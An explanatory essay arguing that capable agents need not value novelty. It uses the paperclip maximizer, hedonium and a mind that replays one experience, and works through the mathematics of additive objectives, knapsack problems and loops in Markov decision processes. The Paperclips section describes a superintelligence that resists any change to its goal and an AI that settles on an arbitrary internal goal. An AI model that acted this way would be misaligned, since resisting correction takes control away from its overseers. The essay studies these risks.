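# Tiling the universe with one optimal pattern as a counterexample to convergent novelty-seeking

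## The claim that capable agents seek novelty, and three cases against it

In writing about advanced artificial intelligence and the far future, tiling means filling all available matter, space or time with copies of one pattern, which may be an object, an experience, a life or a whole society. Several authors have imagined agents that would do this if they could, and use them to test the hope that a mind capable enough to reshape the world would also come to care about variety and discovery, so that whatever it built would at least be interesting.

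Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two AI researchers who think this hope is misplaced, present a defender's case for it in *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, on the If Anyone Builds It website that accompanies their 2025 book. Their defender says that "AIs would inevitably value novelty and variety and the creative spirit," since nothing could be truly intelligent while it stayed in a rut and refused to learn. People do hold something like this view, though an opponent's summary can make it sound cruder than it is. Some readers of Yudkowsky's earlier essays replied that boredom would arise in practically any goal-directed system, because getting stuck on one action is such a common way to fail. On this view, a machine that has to do science and build spaceships needs to explore, and a good planner will make sure it does. One reader gave the example of a gold-mining machine, which would never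 tire of digging holes but would soon tire of research that brought in no gold.

The gold-mining machine needs new information for a while to get gold, whereas the lover of the creative spirit likes new things for their own sake. Much of the disagreement comes from confusing these two motives, so it helps to define the terms first.

### Liking novelty and needing it

An agent wants a terminal value for its own sake and an instrumental value because it helps to get something else. People open car doors to get into cars, and *If Anyone Builds It* describes a thought experiment about a drug that would make opening a car door delightful in itself. It would be strange to want this drug, because it would make nobody better at buying groceries, and a person who took it might stand in the street opening and closing the door and never drive off.

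Animals that investigated their surroundings learned things that helped them survive, and evolution gave them a feeling that kept them investigating. Humans now enjoy finding things out for its own sake, even when the knowledge is of no use, much as they enjoy sex with contraception. Yudkowsky and Soares divide human curiosity into an impulse to investigate, enjoyment of investigating, and approval of that enjoyment, which leads people to treat knowledge as worth having in itself. A capable agent needs the useful information, but the enjoyment and approval are the human way of getting it.

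An expected utility maximizer scores each possible outcome of an action, multiplies each score by the outcome's probability, adds up the results, and takes the action with the highest total. Suppose it scores outcomes by the number of paperclips in them. A proven factory would certainly make 900 paperclips. The agent gives an untried design an even chance of making 2,000 or none. The untried design has an expected score of 1,000, so the agent builds it.

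Now suppose the agent can first run a test that reveals whether the design works. Half the time the test comes back good and the agent makes 2,000 paperclips. The other half of the time it falls back on the proven factory and makes 900. The expected score is 0.5 × 2,000 + 0.5 × 900 = 1,450, which is 450 more than without the test. Decision theorists call this difference the value of information. The agent should give up as many as 450 paperclips to run the test, and an onlooker might well call it curious for doing so. Once the result is in, the agent has no reason to run the test again, because it would learn nothing new.

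The obvious objection is that nobody can predict the value of some discoveries, as when a person digs at an odd patch of earth for no particular reason and finds treasure. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a mind could notice how often such digging had been worthwhile, form the general idea of information that proves valuable in unforeseen ways, and set aside some effort to look for it, checking odd patches of earth only when that takes little effort. They also doubt that human curiosity is well tuned to usefulness. People were long content to explain lightning by an angry Thor, and students often find the real explanation dull, though it has far more practical value. This reasoning seems fairly ordinary, and it establishes that a mind could do without the feeling of curiosity. It doesn't settle which minds developers will produce, and Yudkowsky and Soares allow that language models may end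 up with some instrumental strategies mixed into their terminal values, as humans did.

An agent that learns by trial and error faces a trade-off between exploration, which means trying options to learn how good they are, and exploitation, which means using the best option known. The textbook example, which *If Anyone Builds It* repeats, is a row of levers that give different rewards, with too little time to pull them all. A good player pulls some of them, estimates how much the rewards vary, and then stays with one lever until time runs out. Once further learning is no longer expected to increase the total reward, the player has no reason to pull a different lever for variety.

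### Four versions of the claim

With these terms the claim about novelty splits into four:

- **Universal taste:** every capable agent values novelty terminally.
- **Common taste:** most capable agents value novelty terminally.
- **Temporary need:** every capable agent seeks novelty instrumentally at some stage.
- **Permanent need:** every capable agent seeks novelty instrumentally for ever.

Universal taste is the boldest version of the claim and the easiest to refute. It covers every capable agent, so a single possible counterexample refutes it, however unlikely it is that anyone will ever build such an agent. A defender could avoid this by defining "intelligent" to include a love of novelty, as the remark about ruts seems to do. But people make the argument because they want to know what a very powerful machine would do, and failing to meet that definition would not make a machine that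 can outplan everyone on Earth any safer.

Counterexamples cannot refute common taste, the claim that most capable agents seek novelty, because a claim about most agents allows exceptions. Refuting it requires a claim about likelihood, either among all possible minds or among those that evolution, training and competition would actually produce. Yudkowsky makes a rival claim about possible minds in his 2009 essay *Value is Fragile*, reproduced on the website Read the Sequences. He thinks the vast majority of possible expected utility maximizers would explore only as much as is efficient and spend most of their time exploiting the best option found so far. Even if he is right, the minds people build may not be typical of possible minds, and may not be expected utility maximizers at all.

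The same essay considers an argument that survival will make the taste for novelty common: boredom evolved in humans because it was useful, so minds that lack it will fail to thrive and will disappear. Yudkowsky replies that natural selection turned useful policies into unconditional emotions, and that the human demand for a steady trickle of novelty is one particular algorithm that evolution happened to hit on. This explains where boredom came from, but it is a weaker answer to the claim that minds without it will disappear. As at least one reader complained, continuing competition might force everyone to keep learning for as long as it lasted. But competition rewards the learning itself, so a competitor that learned without enjoying it would do just as well, and perhaps better.

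Temporary need is also a claim about every agent, so a single exception would refute it. The tiling agents are not exceptions, because each has to find its pattern and work out how to make it before it can start copying. An exception would have to start out knowing everything useful to it. Yudkowsky grants that maximizers explore, and someone who values novelty can accept temporary need without much trouble. But it offers them little reassurance, since it is compatible with almost any future after the exploring stops.

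The claim that capable agents always need novelty is false if even one could rationally stop exploring. The player of levers stops, and so does a cheesecake-loving superintelligence that Yudkowsky and Soares imagine. Some of Yudkowsky's critics doubt that stopping would ever make sense for an agent with large ambitions, because a project such as spreading through the galaxy involves such vast experiments that the agent would keep learning for an extremely long time. This objection doesn't show that the learning would never end, but it is fair against anyone who expects the repetition to start soon.

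### Paperclips

The best-known tiling agent is the paperclip maker in Nick Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). Bostrom uses it to argue that artificial minds need not have humanlike motives. It is a superintelligence whose sole goal is "to manufacture as many paperclips as possible" and that would resist any attempt to alter that goal. He defines a superintelligence as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, including scientific creativity. The agent would therefore be highly creative, but it would value creating things only as a way to make more paperclips.

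Later in the paper, Bostrom says this could happen if well-meaning programmers made a big mistake in designing the machine's goal system. The machine would then turn first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories.

*Paperclip maximizer*, an Alignment Forum reference entry by Yudkowsky and others, defines the goal exactly. The agent's utility is linear in the number of paperclips multiplied by the number of seconds each one lasts, over the lifetime of the universe. Ten paperclips that last a hundred seconds therefore count as much as a hundred that last ten seconds, and the trillionth paperclip adds as much utility as the first if it lasts as long. The agent need not be all-knowing. It only has to always prefer, of any two actions whose consequences it has evaluated, the one it expects to lead to more paperclips.

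It is uncertain who thought of the example first. The earliest known public mention is in a message Yudkowsky sent to the Extropians mailing list on 11 March 2003. He referred in passing to hostile AIs with no quality except pure computational intelligence, devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips, and gave no sign that he was introducing something new. Bostrom presented his paper at a conference in Baden-Baden held from 28 July to 2 August 2003 and put it on his website within days, nearly five months after Yudkowsky's message. But authors submit conference papers well ahead of the conference, so Bostrom may have been writing his at about the time Yudkowsky posted, or before. The paper cites two works by Yudkowsky on other points and credits nobody for the paperclips. Yudkowsky remembers writing an earlier and fuller message, and in 2023 he offered $200 to anyone who could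 find it, but no such message has been found.

The wiki at LessWrong, the forum that grew up around Yudkowsky's essays, has credited both men. An older version of its *Paperclip maximizer* entry credits Bostrom with first describing the agent, while a later LessWrong entry credits Yudkowsky with first mentioning it. On the evidence so far, both could be right, since Yudkowsky's message mentions the agent and Bostrom's paper describes it.

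The later entry renames the agent a "squiggle maximizer" and adds a historical note about what the example was for. Many people took it as a story about an AI told to make paperclips, and so as a warning about giving a machine the wrong goal, which AI researchers call an outer alignment failure. Yudkowsky has since said he meant an inner alignment failure, in which people give the AI some other goal and its internal processes settle on one that looks completely arbitrary from the outside. In 2018 he described a utility function that seems random to us and that happens to get the most utility per gram from tiny molecular structures shaped like paperclips.

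His 2003 message is too brief to settle whether he meant this at the time. Bostrom's remark about the programmers' mistake fits the reading that Yudkowsky rejects, so readers who took the story that way had some basis for it. Both readings have much the same implication for novelty-seeking, because in each a highly capable agent ends up with a goal that repetition serves. The squiggles show more clearly than the paperclips that nobody has to choose the pattern or even have a word for it. The pattern is whatever the goal happens to reward most for a given amount of matter.

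Venkat Arun, of the University of Texas at Austin, has questioned whether the resulting world would be as barren as the goal. Arun suggests that paperclip production could generate exploration, cooperation, conflict, evolution and perhaps even culture as side effects. A small ecosystem of rogue machines might survive by evading the maximizer's defences, much as some viruses may have begun as genetic material that escaped from cells. This is speculation, and a sufficiently competent maximizer would presumably try to stop rogue machines that used up its metal. Even in Arun's scenario, the maximizer itself has no taste for novelty, so it is still a counterexample to the claim that all capable agents seek it. But the scenario makes it less clear that pursuing a monotonous goal would wipe out variety in the universe.

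### Hedonium

Hedonium is matter arranged to produce the most pleasure per unit of resources. It is harder to dismiss than the paperclip example, which a defender of novelty may say shows only that silly goals have silly results, because some moral philosophers hold the goal behind hedonium. The Effective Altruism Forum's *Hedonium* entry credits the term to a 2012 essay by Carl Shulman on whether pain and pleasure are equally energy-efficient. Yudkowsky was already writing in 2009 of aliens who might collapse themselves into "orgasmium", which LessWrong gives as another name for the same substance. The term "utilitronium" can be broader, covering whatever a utilitarian takes to be the ultimate bearer of value, such as satisfied preferences.

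Bostrom (2014) considers an AI whose final goal is hedonism. It might first produce computronium, which is matter organised in the best way for computation, and use it to run digital minds in states of euphoria. The passage circulates online as part of his *Science AMA series* session on Reddit, but the page number attached to it, 140, suggests that it comes from his book *Superintelligence*.

The AI then saves resources by leaving out any mental faculty that is not essential to pleasure, which could mean simulating the reward circuitry without memory, sensory perception, executive function or language. It might also simulate the minds coarsely, without the lower-level processes in their neurons. It might replace frequently repeated computations with lookups in a table of precomputed answers, and it might let many minds share most of their underlying machinery. Bostrom thinks such tricks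 could greatly increase the pleasure produced from a given amount of resources.

The AI first removes the faculties a mind would need to encounter anything new. Without memory or perception, a mind cannot learn or compare this moment with the last, so it cannot get bored. An AI that began with whole, euphoric people might have had to deal with their restlessness, but removing these faculties for efficiency also prevents it.

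As Bostrom words it, the AI takes any shortcut that is harmless according to its own definition of pleasure. If that definition is wrong, the shortcuts could remove the experience along with the overheads, and the result would contain no more experience than a heap of paperclips. Even if the definition is right, the result would be a great deal of bliss and very little else, and people disagree about whether that would be good.

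### The replayed moment

Unlike the agent behind hedonium, which cares about only one thing, the mind Yudkowsky imagines in *Value is Fragile* has almost all human values, including morals. It lacks only boredom, by which he means the desire not to do the same thing over and over again. He writes that such a mind would go on "replaying a single highly optimized experience, over and over and over again" until the end of time and as far out as it could ever reach.

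Yudkowsky does not think that people should get bored of every activity they repeat. Breathing is too small a matter to vary and supports everything else they do, and thinking is general enough to include an immense number of different thoughts. He thinks boredom should apply to activities between these extremes, such as playing the same level of a video game forever, even if the pixels change colour each time. The novelty he has in mind comes from learning something new.

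Yudkowsky also describes two other minds in the essay. The first wants the feelings of having made a discovery, found a perfect lover or helped a friend, and does not care whether any of these things happened. It feels that it is meeting incredible novelty, but it is mistaken. The second has no concern for subjective experience and makes genuine discoveries that nobody is there to enjoy, though Yudkowsky admits he does not know whether this is possible. The replaying mind differs from both because it has no objection to going without novelty altogether.

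Yudkowsky uses all three to support the thesis in his title, that human value has more than one dimension whose loss alone would make the future worthless. He acknowledges that he states the conclusion there and leaves most of the reasons to his earlier posts. The replayed moment is therefore best read as an illustration, and how persuasive it is depends on whether the reader finds the mind he describes coherent.

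Yudkowsky later argued for the thesis in *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (2011), a conference paper condensed from a longer one. The paper is about how to ensure that a self-improving and eventually superintelligent system has a good outcome. Yudkowsky argues that the problem is solvable, but not by any simple design. He thinks a wise strategy would have the system learn human values in detail and base its own on them. He fears that a designer could list nearly everything people care about and still leave out the one value that would keep the future from replaying a single moment.

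Yudkowsky has since retold the case in different forms. In a later summary that refers to both the essay and the paper, the agent is an alien species that shares almost all of human value but is much less prone to boredom. The aliens devote most of their computing power to repeating a single peak experience, with slightly different pixel colours each time. So an agent need not lack boredom entirely, and having too little of it might be enough to produce this outcome. In an interview, he also described an AI that takes stars apart for raw materials and builds whole civilisations full of minds, all having the most exciting experience ever, again and again.

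The civilisations help with what seems to be the main difficulty in the case, whether anyone could remove boredom and leave the rest of human value intact. Someone who values real discoveries wants to find out what was unknown, and repeating a discovery doesn't do that. Friendship as people know it takes years. A mind that kept these values might therefore need a good deal of variety even without boredom. But suppose the pattern is as large as a complete life or society, and each copy knows nothing of the others. Then the discoveries are new to the people who make them, friendships have time to develop, and the agent can still repeat the whole pattern without end. Whether that would satisfy the value of discovery depends on whether a finding only has to be new to the person who makes it. Human intuitions on this seem unsettled, probably because nobody has had to decide.

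### How close each agent is to us

| Case | What the agent repeats | Does anyone experience it? | Which human values are missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paperclips | A small object | No | Nearly all of them |
| Hedonium | A state of pleasure, in minds cut down to what pleasure needs | Yes, if the AI has defined pleasure correctly | Nearly all except pleasure |
| Replayed moment | One superb experience, or a society of minds having it | Yes, and richly | Boredom |

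A single possible agent that doesn't seek novelty is enough to refute the claim that all capable agents do, so the mind that replays one moment is no stronger a counterexample than the paperclip maximizer. It is, however, harder for a defender of the claim to answer. The defender can say that the paperclip maximizer's goal is too simple and suggest that a richer mind would turn out better, or say that the hedonium maker has mistaken one good for the whole of the good. Neither reply works against a mind that already has love, loyalty, humour and a sense of beauty. This case is close to a controlled experiment, because only the taste for novelty has been removed. If that taste followed from intelligence, or from intelligence together with the rest of human value, this mind would have it.

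The closeness counts both against and for common taste. It suggests that people could try hard to give a machine human values, get almost all of them right, and still end up with endless repetition. But boredom is a familiar part of human nature, so a process good enough to pick up nearly everything else people care about might be expected to pick it up too.

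## Why an objective that adds up favours a single pattern

The paperclip maximizer, the hedonium maker and the mind that replays one moment want very different things, but all three have an additive objective, meaning a score in which each copy of a pattern adds the same amount however many copies already exist. For the replaying mind, this is what lacking boredom means, since the billionth replay is worth as much to it as the first. Given such a score and limited resources, tiling follows from a short piece of algebra, but it no longer follows after fairly small changes to the score.

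### The best yield takes everything

Suppose an agent has R units of some resource, such as matter, and knows how to make several patterns. Each copy of pattern i uses cᵢ units and adds vᵢ to the score. The agent wants to choose the number of copies of each pattern, nᵢ, to maximise the total score, Σ nᵢvᵢ, without using more than R units, so Σ nᵢcᵢ ≤ R.

The best choice depends on each pattern's yield, vᵢ/cᵢ, which is the value it gives per unit of resource. If the highest yield on the list is y, no unit of resource can produce more than y, so the total value cannot exceed yR. The agent reaches that limit only by spending every unit on patterns with yield y. If just one pattern has that yield, the agent must spend everything on it to reach the limit.

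The agent does best by putting all its resources into the better pattern, even if that pattern is only one per cent better. Suppose one pattern yields 5.00 per unit of resources and another yields 4.95, and the agent has a million units. Using them all on the better pattern gives 5,000,000, an even split gives 4,975,000, and using them all on the other gives 4,950,000. Each unit moved to the worse pattern lowers the total by 0.05, and nothing makes up for the loss. This feels wrong at first, probably because people don't treat their own pleasures this way, and someone who likes one restaurant one per cent better than another still goes to both.

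*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) relies on a general version of the result. A linear function on a polytope (a shape with flat sides) reaches its maximum at one or more of the corners. With two patterns, the allocations within the agent's budget form a triangle, whose corners are using none of the budget, using all of it on the first pattern, and using all of it on the second. If the two yields are exactly equal, all mixtures that use the whole budget are equally good, and the agent has no reason to seek or avoid variety.

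Real patterns come in whole copies, and half a paperclip may be worth nothing. This turns the task into the unbounded knapsack problem, where the goal is to fill a bag of limited capacity for the most profit, using any number of copies of each item. Becker and Buriol (2019), in *An empirical analysis of exact algorithms for the unbounded knapsack problem*, call the item with the highest ratio of profit to weight the best item, and describe a property that Gilmore and Gomory published in 1966. Above a certain capacity, one can always fill a bag optimally by adding one copy of the best item to an optimal filling of a slightly smaller bag.

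Suppose pattern A uses 10 units and adds 50 to the score, while pattern B uses 3 units and adds 14.85, so that the scores per unit are again 5.00 and 4.95. With 100 units, the agent should make ten As. With 101 units, it should make eight As and seven Bs, for a score of 503.95, because ten As would leave a unit unused and score only 500. But it never needs ten Bs, because it can replace them with three As, which use the same 30 units and add 150 instead of 148.5. B therefore never gets more than 27 units, however many the agent has. *Faster Knapsack Algorithms via Bounded Monotone Min-Plus-Convolution* (2022) uses the same swap in a proof. More generally, the agent can use all its units on the best pattern except a remainder smaller than the square of the most units any one pattern uses, which here means fewer than 100 units. *More on Change-Making and Related Problems* (2021) uses this limit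 to speed up its algorithm.

The assumption of a single budget matters more than the rounding. Suppose patterns need both matter and energy, and the agent has 100 units of each and can't convert one into the other. A copy of pattern C takes 2 units of matter and 1 of energy, a copy of D takes 1 of matter and 2 of energy, and each copy of either adds 5 to the score. An agent that makes only Cs runs out of matter after 50 copies and scores 250, and one that makes only Ds runs out of energy at the same point. An agent that makes 33 of each scores 330. The best allocation is still at a corner of the polytope, but that corner now mixes two patterns. An agent with ten separate scarce resources might need ten patterns. This is a real exception to the single-pattern result, but it adds little variety, since the outcome could equally be described as tiling with a unit made of one C and one D.

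### When each further copy adds less

The restaurant-goer has diminishing returns per kind: each further copy of one kind adds less than the copy before. Suppose that resources x spent on a kind with yield v produce v√x instead of vx, so that doubling the value takes four times the resources. The agent then does best by dividing its resources so that the next unit would add the same amount to every kind. This means v/(2√x) is equal for all kinds, so x is proportional to v². For yields of 5, 4 and 3, the squares are 25, 16 and 9, so the kinds get 50, 32 and 18 per cent of the budget. With 100 units, this mixture produces a value of about 70.7, against 50 for spending everything on the best kind. The patterns with yields of 5.00 and 4.95 now get 50.5 and 49.5 per cent, whereas the first took the entire budget when value was vx.

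The square root is only one possible curve. If a pattern with yield v produces v times x to the power a from resources x, with a between 0 and 1, its share of the resources is proportional to v to the power 1/(1 − a). The table shows the resulting shares for yields of 5, 4 and 3, along with those for a logarithmic curve, where each share is proportional to v.

| Value from resources x | Share for yield 5 | Share for yield 4 | Share for yield 3 |
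|---|---|---|---|
| v × x (additive) | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| v × x^0.9 | 89.8% | 9.6% | 0.5% |
| v × √x | 50% | 32% | 18% |
| v × log x | 41.7% | 33.3% | 25% |

When a is 0.9, returns diminish so slowly that the best kind still makes up nearly nine-tenths of everything. No sharp line separates tiling from variety, and an agent with a weak taste for variety could produce a future quite close to a monoculture. This fits Yudkowsky's later version of the replayed moment, in which the aliens are merely much less prone to boredom than people.

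With some curves, the agent spends nothing on the weaker kinds until it has enough resources. If spending x resources on a kind produces a value of v × ln(1 + x), the first resources spent on that kind add value at a rate of v. The agent spends only on the best kind until that kind's rate drops from 5 to 4, which takes a quarter of a unit, and it starts on the kind with yield 3 once it has spent one unit in all. Under this score, a bigger budget increases variety, whereas in the knapsack problem it makes every item except the best less important.

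Each of these agents settles on a fixed mixture of kinds it already knows and makes more of it for as long as resources last, without looking for anything new. Such an agent would add a fourth kind more readily than an additive agent would, because the fourth kind need not beat the best one to get a share of the resources. Whether it keeps looking for one depends on how much of its resources the search would use. Whether further copies of a good life really are worth less is an ethical question on which philosophers disagree.

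Diminishing returns on the total, by contrast, don't lead the agent to make more than one pattern. Suppose its score is the square root of the summed value of everything it makes. The trillionth paperclip then adds far less than the first, but staples or symphonies made at that point would count for just as little, because their value would go into the same total. In the example with a million units, the better pattern scores √5,000,000, or about 2,236, and the other scores about 2,225. Any score that always rises with the total ranks the options in the same order, so the agent still makes one pattern. This no longer holds if the score has a ceiling. An agent that wants a thousand paperclips and gains nothing from more has no preference about what happens to the remaining matter, provided it is certain that it has its thousand.

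### Not knowing which pattern counts

An agent may be unsure what its goal favours. A hedonium maker, for example, might not know which of two physical processes produces pleasure. Suppose it is sure that only one of them can, and thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that it is process A and a 40 per cent chance that it is process B. Each unit of resource that goes to the right process adds 5 to the score.

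If the score is additive, uncertainty changes very little. Process A has an expected yield of 3 per unit and process B an expected yield of 2, so the agent puts everything into A. Splitting the budget 60 to 40 between A and B would give an expected 2.6 per unit. The agent accepts a 40 per cent chance of filling the universe with something worthless, and would also accept a 49 per cent chance.

Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, describe a similar case about charity. Jane gives 60 per cent credence to a moral theory on which a dollar for deworming does five times as much good as a dollar for soup kitchens, and 40 per cent to a theory that reverses the two. If she gives d per cent of her money to deworming, the expected value is 260 + 0.8d, which is 308 if she splits the money 60/40 to match her credences and 340 if she gives it all to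 deworming. Many people would still split the money, and Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant count this result against maximizing expected value in moral questions.

Diminishing returns on the total made no difference when outcomes were certain, but they do here. Suppose the hedonium maker's score is the square root of the pleasure it produces. It then maximizes 0.6√x + 0.4√(1 − x), where x is the share of resources that goes to process A. The best shares are proportional to the squares of the probabilities, 0.36 to 0.16, so A gets about 69 per cent and B about 31 per cent. On average the agent then gets 72 per cent of the score it would get if it knew which process produced pleasure, against 60 per cent if it had put everything into A. With a logarithmic score, the shares would match the probabilities exactly, 60 to 40. The agent spreads its resources because, on these scores, ending up with no pleasure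 is so much worse than ending up with less than the maximum.

An agent with diminishing returns on the total still does not always hedge. If A will yield either 5 or 6 and B will certainly yield 4.95, A does better in every case, so the agent puts everything into A however steeply its returns diminish. When such an agent does hedge, it does so because it is uncertain, not because it values variety. If the hedonium maker learned that B was the right process, it would put everything into B, and it would give up a lot of resources to find out which process was right.

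An agent could also spread its resources because it didn't maximize expected value. In the procedure that Kaczmarek and colleagues recommend, an imaginary representative of each theory owns a share of the resources equal to the agent's credence in that theory, and the representatives may trade. For Jane, this gives the 60 to 40 split. But trade can also lead to a single recipient. In another case, Jane splits her credence evenly between a theory that favours more births and one that favours fewer. If she gave half her savings to a fertility programme and half to contraception, the two would cancel out. Mosquito nets have some value on both theories, so the representatives agree to spend the whole sum on those. An agent that bargained like this over patterns might well tile the universe with a compromise that neither theory ranked first.

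### Loops in time

So far the agent has chosen how much of each pattern to make. With the replayed moment, it repeatedly chooses what to do next, and the standard model for this is a finite Markov decision process. The model has finite sets of states and actions, a probability for each possible next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each step. The agent's past affects what happens next only through its current state. The agent maximizes its expected total reward, usually with a discount factor γ below 1, so that a reward t steps ahead counts γᵗ times as much as a reward now.

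Grand-Clément proves the "fundamental theorem of MDPs": every process of this kind has an optimal policy that is fixed, meaning that the agent takes the same action every time it visits a given state. Policies that depend on the whole history or choose actions at random do no better. The proof defines v(s) as the most the agent can expect to collect from state s onwards. This must equal the expected immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state, for whichever action makes that sum largest. Exactly one set of values satisfies this equation in every state, because recalculating v from any guess multiplies the largest error by at most γ. The sum for each action depends only on the state and the action, so the best action in a state is the same on every visit. Choosing at random between two actions gives a weighted average of their values, which cannot beat the better one,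 just as a mixture of patterns couldn't beat the pattern with the best yield.

Now suppose that each action has only one possible result. If an agent with a fixed policy returns to an earlier state, it repeats the same steps forever. If there are N states, it must return to one within N steps. Asadi, Chatterjee and de Raaij (2025), in *Lower Bound on Howard Policy Iteration for Deterministic Markov Decision Processes*, describe the path as lasso-shaped, a stretch of unrepeated states that leads into a loop. The long-run average reward is the average around the loop.

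The loop can involve more than one action. Suppose an agent moves between two states, X and Y. In X it can stay, for a reward of 5, or move to Y, for a reward of 9. In Y it can only move back to X, for a reward of 3. Staying in X averages 5 per step, while alternating averages (9 + 3)/2 = 6, so alternating is the best routine. This remains true with any discount factor γ below 1, because a round trip from X is worth 9 + 3γ, which is more than the 5 + 5γ from staying for two steps.

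This agent changes place at every step only because the changes earn reward, and after two steps it has seen everything it will ever see. An agent's behaviour can therefore look varied even if the agent doesn't value variety.

If the 3 came before the 9, the best choice would depend on the agent's patience. A round trip would be worth 3 + 9γ, which is more than the 5 + 5γ from staying in X for two steps only if γ is above one half. A less patient agent would stay in X. A time limit would also matter. With 101 steps and no discounting, an agent starting in X would do best to make fifty round trips and stay put once, for 605 points. If it alternated all the way, it would finish on a 3 and score 603. The step left over after the round trips corresponds to the leftover space in the knapsack.

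Even when the best routine is a loop through many states, it never has to pass through the same state twice before starting again, as *Regret Analysis in Deterministic Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves. If a loop does visit some state twice, one can cut it there into two smaller loops. The original's average reward is a weighted average of theirs, so at least one of them does as well as the original. Richard Karp's 1978 algorithm finds the best loop in time that grows only with the number of states multiplied by the number of possible moves. But Zhong and Ye (2026) prove in *Policy Iteration Is Not Polynomial for Deterministic Markov Decision Processes* that a popular technique, which improves the policy in every state at once and then repeats, can need a number of rounds that grows exponentially with the number of states.

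The theorem guarantees that some fixed policy is among the best, but other policies may do equally well. If another loop also averaged 6, an agent could switch between the two irregularly, forever, and still average 6 in the long run, provided that switching didn't reduce its reward. Chance can also break up the loop. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, the agent keeps returning to a starting state where it picks one of two actions, and each action leads to a good state or a bad one with some probability. The best policy is to pick the same action every time, but the sequence of good and bad states never settles into a cycle because chance determines each outcome.

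### Rewards that depend on the past

The theorem assumes that the reward depends only on the current step. A reward for going somewhere new violates this, because the same move is rewarded the first time and not the second. Such rewards have practical uses in engineering. *Submodular Reinforcement Learning* (Prajapat, Mutný and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a drone surveying gorilla nests, which learns less from flying over a region once it has covered the neighbouring ones. The paper studies submodular rewards, which have diminishing returns in the sense that adding a new state to a short list of visited states helps at least as much as adding it to a longer list that contains the short one. *Submodular Optimization with Applications to Decision and Control* (2026) surveys more recent work along these lines, including methods that reduce the problem to a series of ordinary ones.

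The theorem applies again if the state includes a record of the past, so that "in X" becomes "in X, having already visited Y". Prajapat and colleagues point out that the number of states then grows exponentially. With 50 places, each visited or not, there are 2⁵⁰ possible records, or about a quadrillion. More important for repetition, an agent that returns to a place with a longer record is in a different state. A fixed policy may therefore assign it a different action, and the agent need not enter a loop while its record keeps changing.

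How long the record can keep changing depends on what is in it. If it holds only which of the 50 places the agent has visited, it can change at most 50 times, after which the agent loops like any other. If it holds only the last few steps, the agent also loops, but the loop is longer. Suppose three activities are worth 5, 4 and 3, but an activity is worth nothing if the agent did it on the previous step. The best routine alternates between the first two. If an activity is worth nothing when the agent did it on either of the previous two steps, the best routine rotates through all three. To avoid ever settling into a loop, the agent needs a record that can grow without limit, and a machine with finite memory can't keep one.

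A finite number of states can still be very large. A memory made of 300 on-off switches has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ states, and an agent that went through a billion of them every second would need more than 10⁶³ times the present age of the universe to get through them all. The loop theorem by itself therefore gives no useful estimate of how soon anyone would see a repeat.

### How large the pattern can be

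The allocation argument applies to any pattern, whether a paperclip or a civilization of a trillion minds with a million years of history. If the civilization takes 10³⁰ times the resources of the paperclip but yields 5.01 units of value per unit of resources, against the paperclip's 5.00, an agent with enough resources makes civilizations.

Additive values favour small patterns for the same reason that the best loop never needs to visit a state twice. If a large pattern is worth only the sum of its parts, its yield is a weighted average of their yields, and the agent does at least as well by copying the best part on its own. If only pleasure counts, and it is added up moment by moment, a society can't be worth more than endless copies of its most efficient moment of pleasure. This is why the AI in Bostrom's hedonium case keeps removing faculties.

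A large pattern beats a small one only if its parts are worth more together than apart, or if the agent can't get the good parts without the others. The agent with two states would prefer the 9 every time, but it has to pass through the 3 to get back to it. Discovery and friendship, which made the replayed moment hard to shrink to a single instant, are similar. So a mind that shared nearly all human values would probably choose a much larger unit than a paperclip maximizer would, even if both were equally willing to repeat their chosen unit.

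The agent might also care how the copies fit together, which the allocation argument ignores. Physicists have studied a similar problem, reviewed by Miękisz (2024) in *Quasicrystal problem*, in which particles of several types occupy the points of a grid and each pair of neighbours contributes some energy. The arrangement with the lowest energy corresponds to the agent's best outcome. On a line, if particles interact only up to some fixed distance, there is always a best arrangement that repeats. This is the loop result again, since reading along the line is like walking through a finite set of states. On a plane, there may be no such arrangement. Raphael Robinson designed a set of 56 square-like tiles, with notches and dents, that can cover the plane with every edge matching, but only in arrangements that never repeat exactly. If an agent lost a point for each mismatched pair of neighbours,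 its score would be a sum of simple local terms, but its best outcome would be an endless pattern with no repeating unit.

This exception would offer little to someone who hopes for a varied future, because the agent uses the same 56 tiles everywhere, and any small patch that occurs in one perfect arrangement occurs equally often in all of them. Miękisz also notes that an arbitrarily small bonus for one type of tile is enough to make the original arrangements no longer the best. And an agent that preferred to repeat itself could come very close to the optimum by copying a block of 1,000 by 1,000 tiles from a perfect arrangement. Mismatches could occur only where blocks meet, which involves at most 2,000 of the roughly two million neighbouring pairs in each block, or 0.1%. With larger blocks, this maximum proportion would be even smaller.

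The problem of the remainder returns when the units are very large. An agent with room for three and a half copies of its favourite civilization has a seventh of its resources left after making three, and it may fill that space with something quite different. If one copy of the best pattern uses up everything within reach, the agent will make it only once by the same calculation, so there is no repetition.

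## How long the search for a better pattern lasts

An agent that makes only copies of its best pattern must first find that pattern. It can't make copies with the resources it uses to search, but if it stops searching too early, it will copy something mediocre forever. Yudkowsky has described how such an agent might divide its resources between searching and copying, in one work of his own and one written with Soares.

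In an early essay on boredom, Yudkowsky imagines a paperclip maximizer that puts some of its resources into thinking of better ways to harvest stars and make paperclips, and the rest into harvesting and manufacture by the best method found so far. At first, preparation takes up much of its resources, and it may harvest for a long time before it makes a single paperclip. As further thought brings smaller improvements, it thinks less and makes more. Yudkowsky wonders whether people tolerate repetition better as they age for a similar reason, since they have less time left to use what they learn. One reader in their sixties replied that they tolerated boredom less than they used to, and that interesting new things had become harder to find.

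The 2025 version of the example, in If Anyone Builds It, is a superintelligence that loves cheesecake. It has to taste cheesecakes to know how good they are, whereas an agent could work out the best titanium cube in advance. With a billion galaxies, it might spend a million years and use up one galaxy trying every plausible kind, never the same one twice, until the expected gains from trying more became infinitesimal. It would then turn the remaining galaxies into the tastiest kind and eat that until the end of time. Yudkowsky and Soares call this a simplified example and don't expect a real superintelligence to care only about cheesecake.

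The paperclip maximizer gradually reduces its search, while the cheesecake eater stops all at once. Neither description includes a calculation of how much searching is worthwhile, but mathematicians have studied closely related problems for almost a century.

### Choosing between two known options

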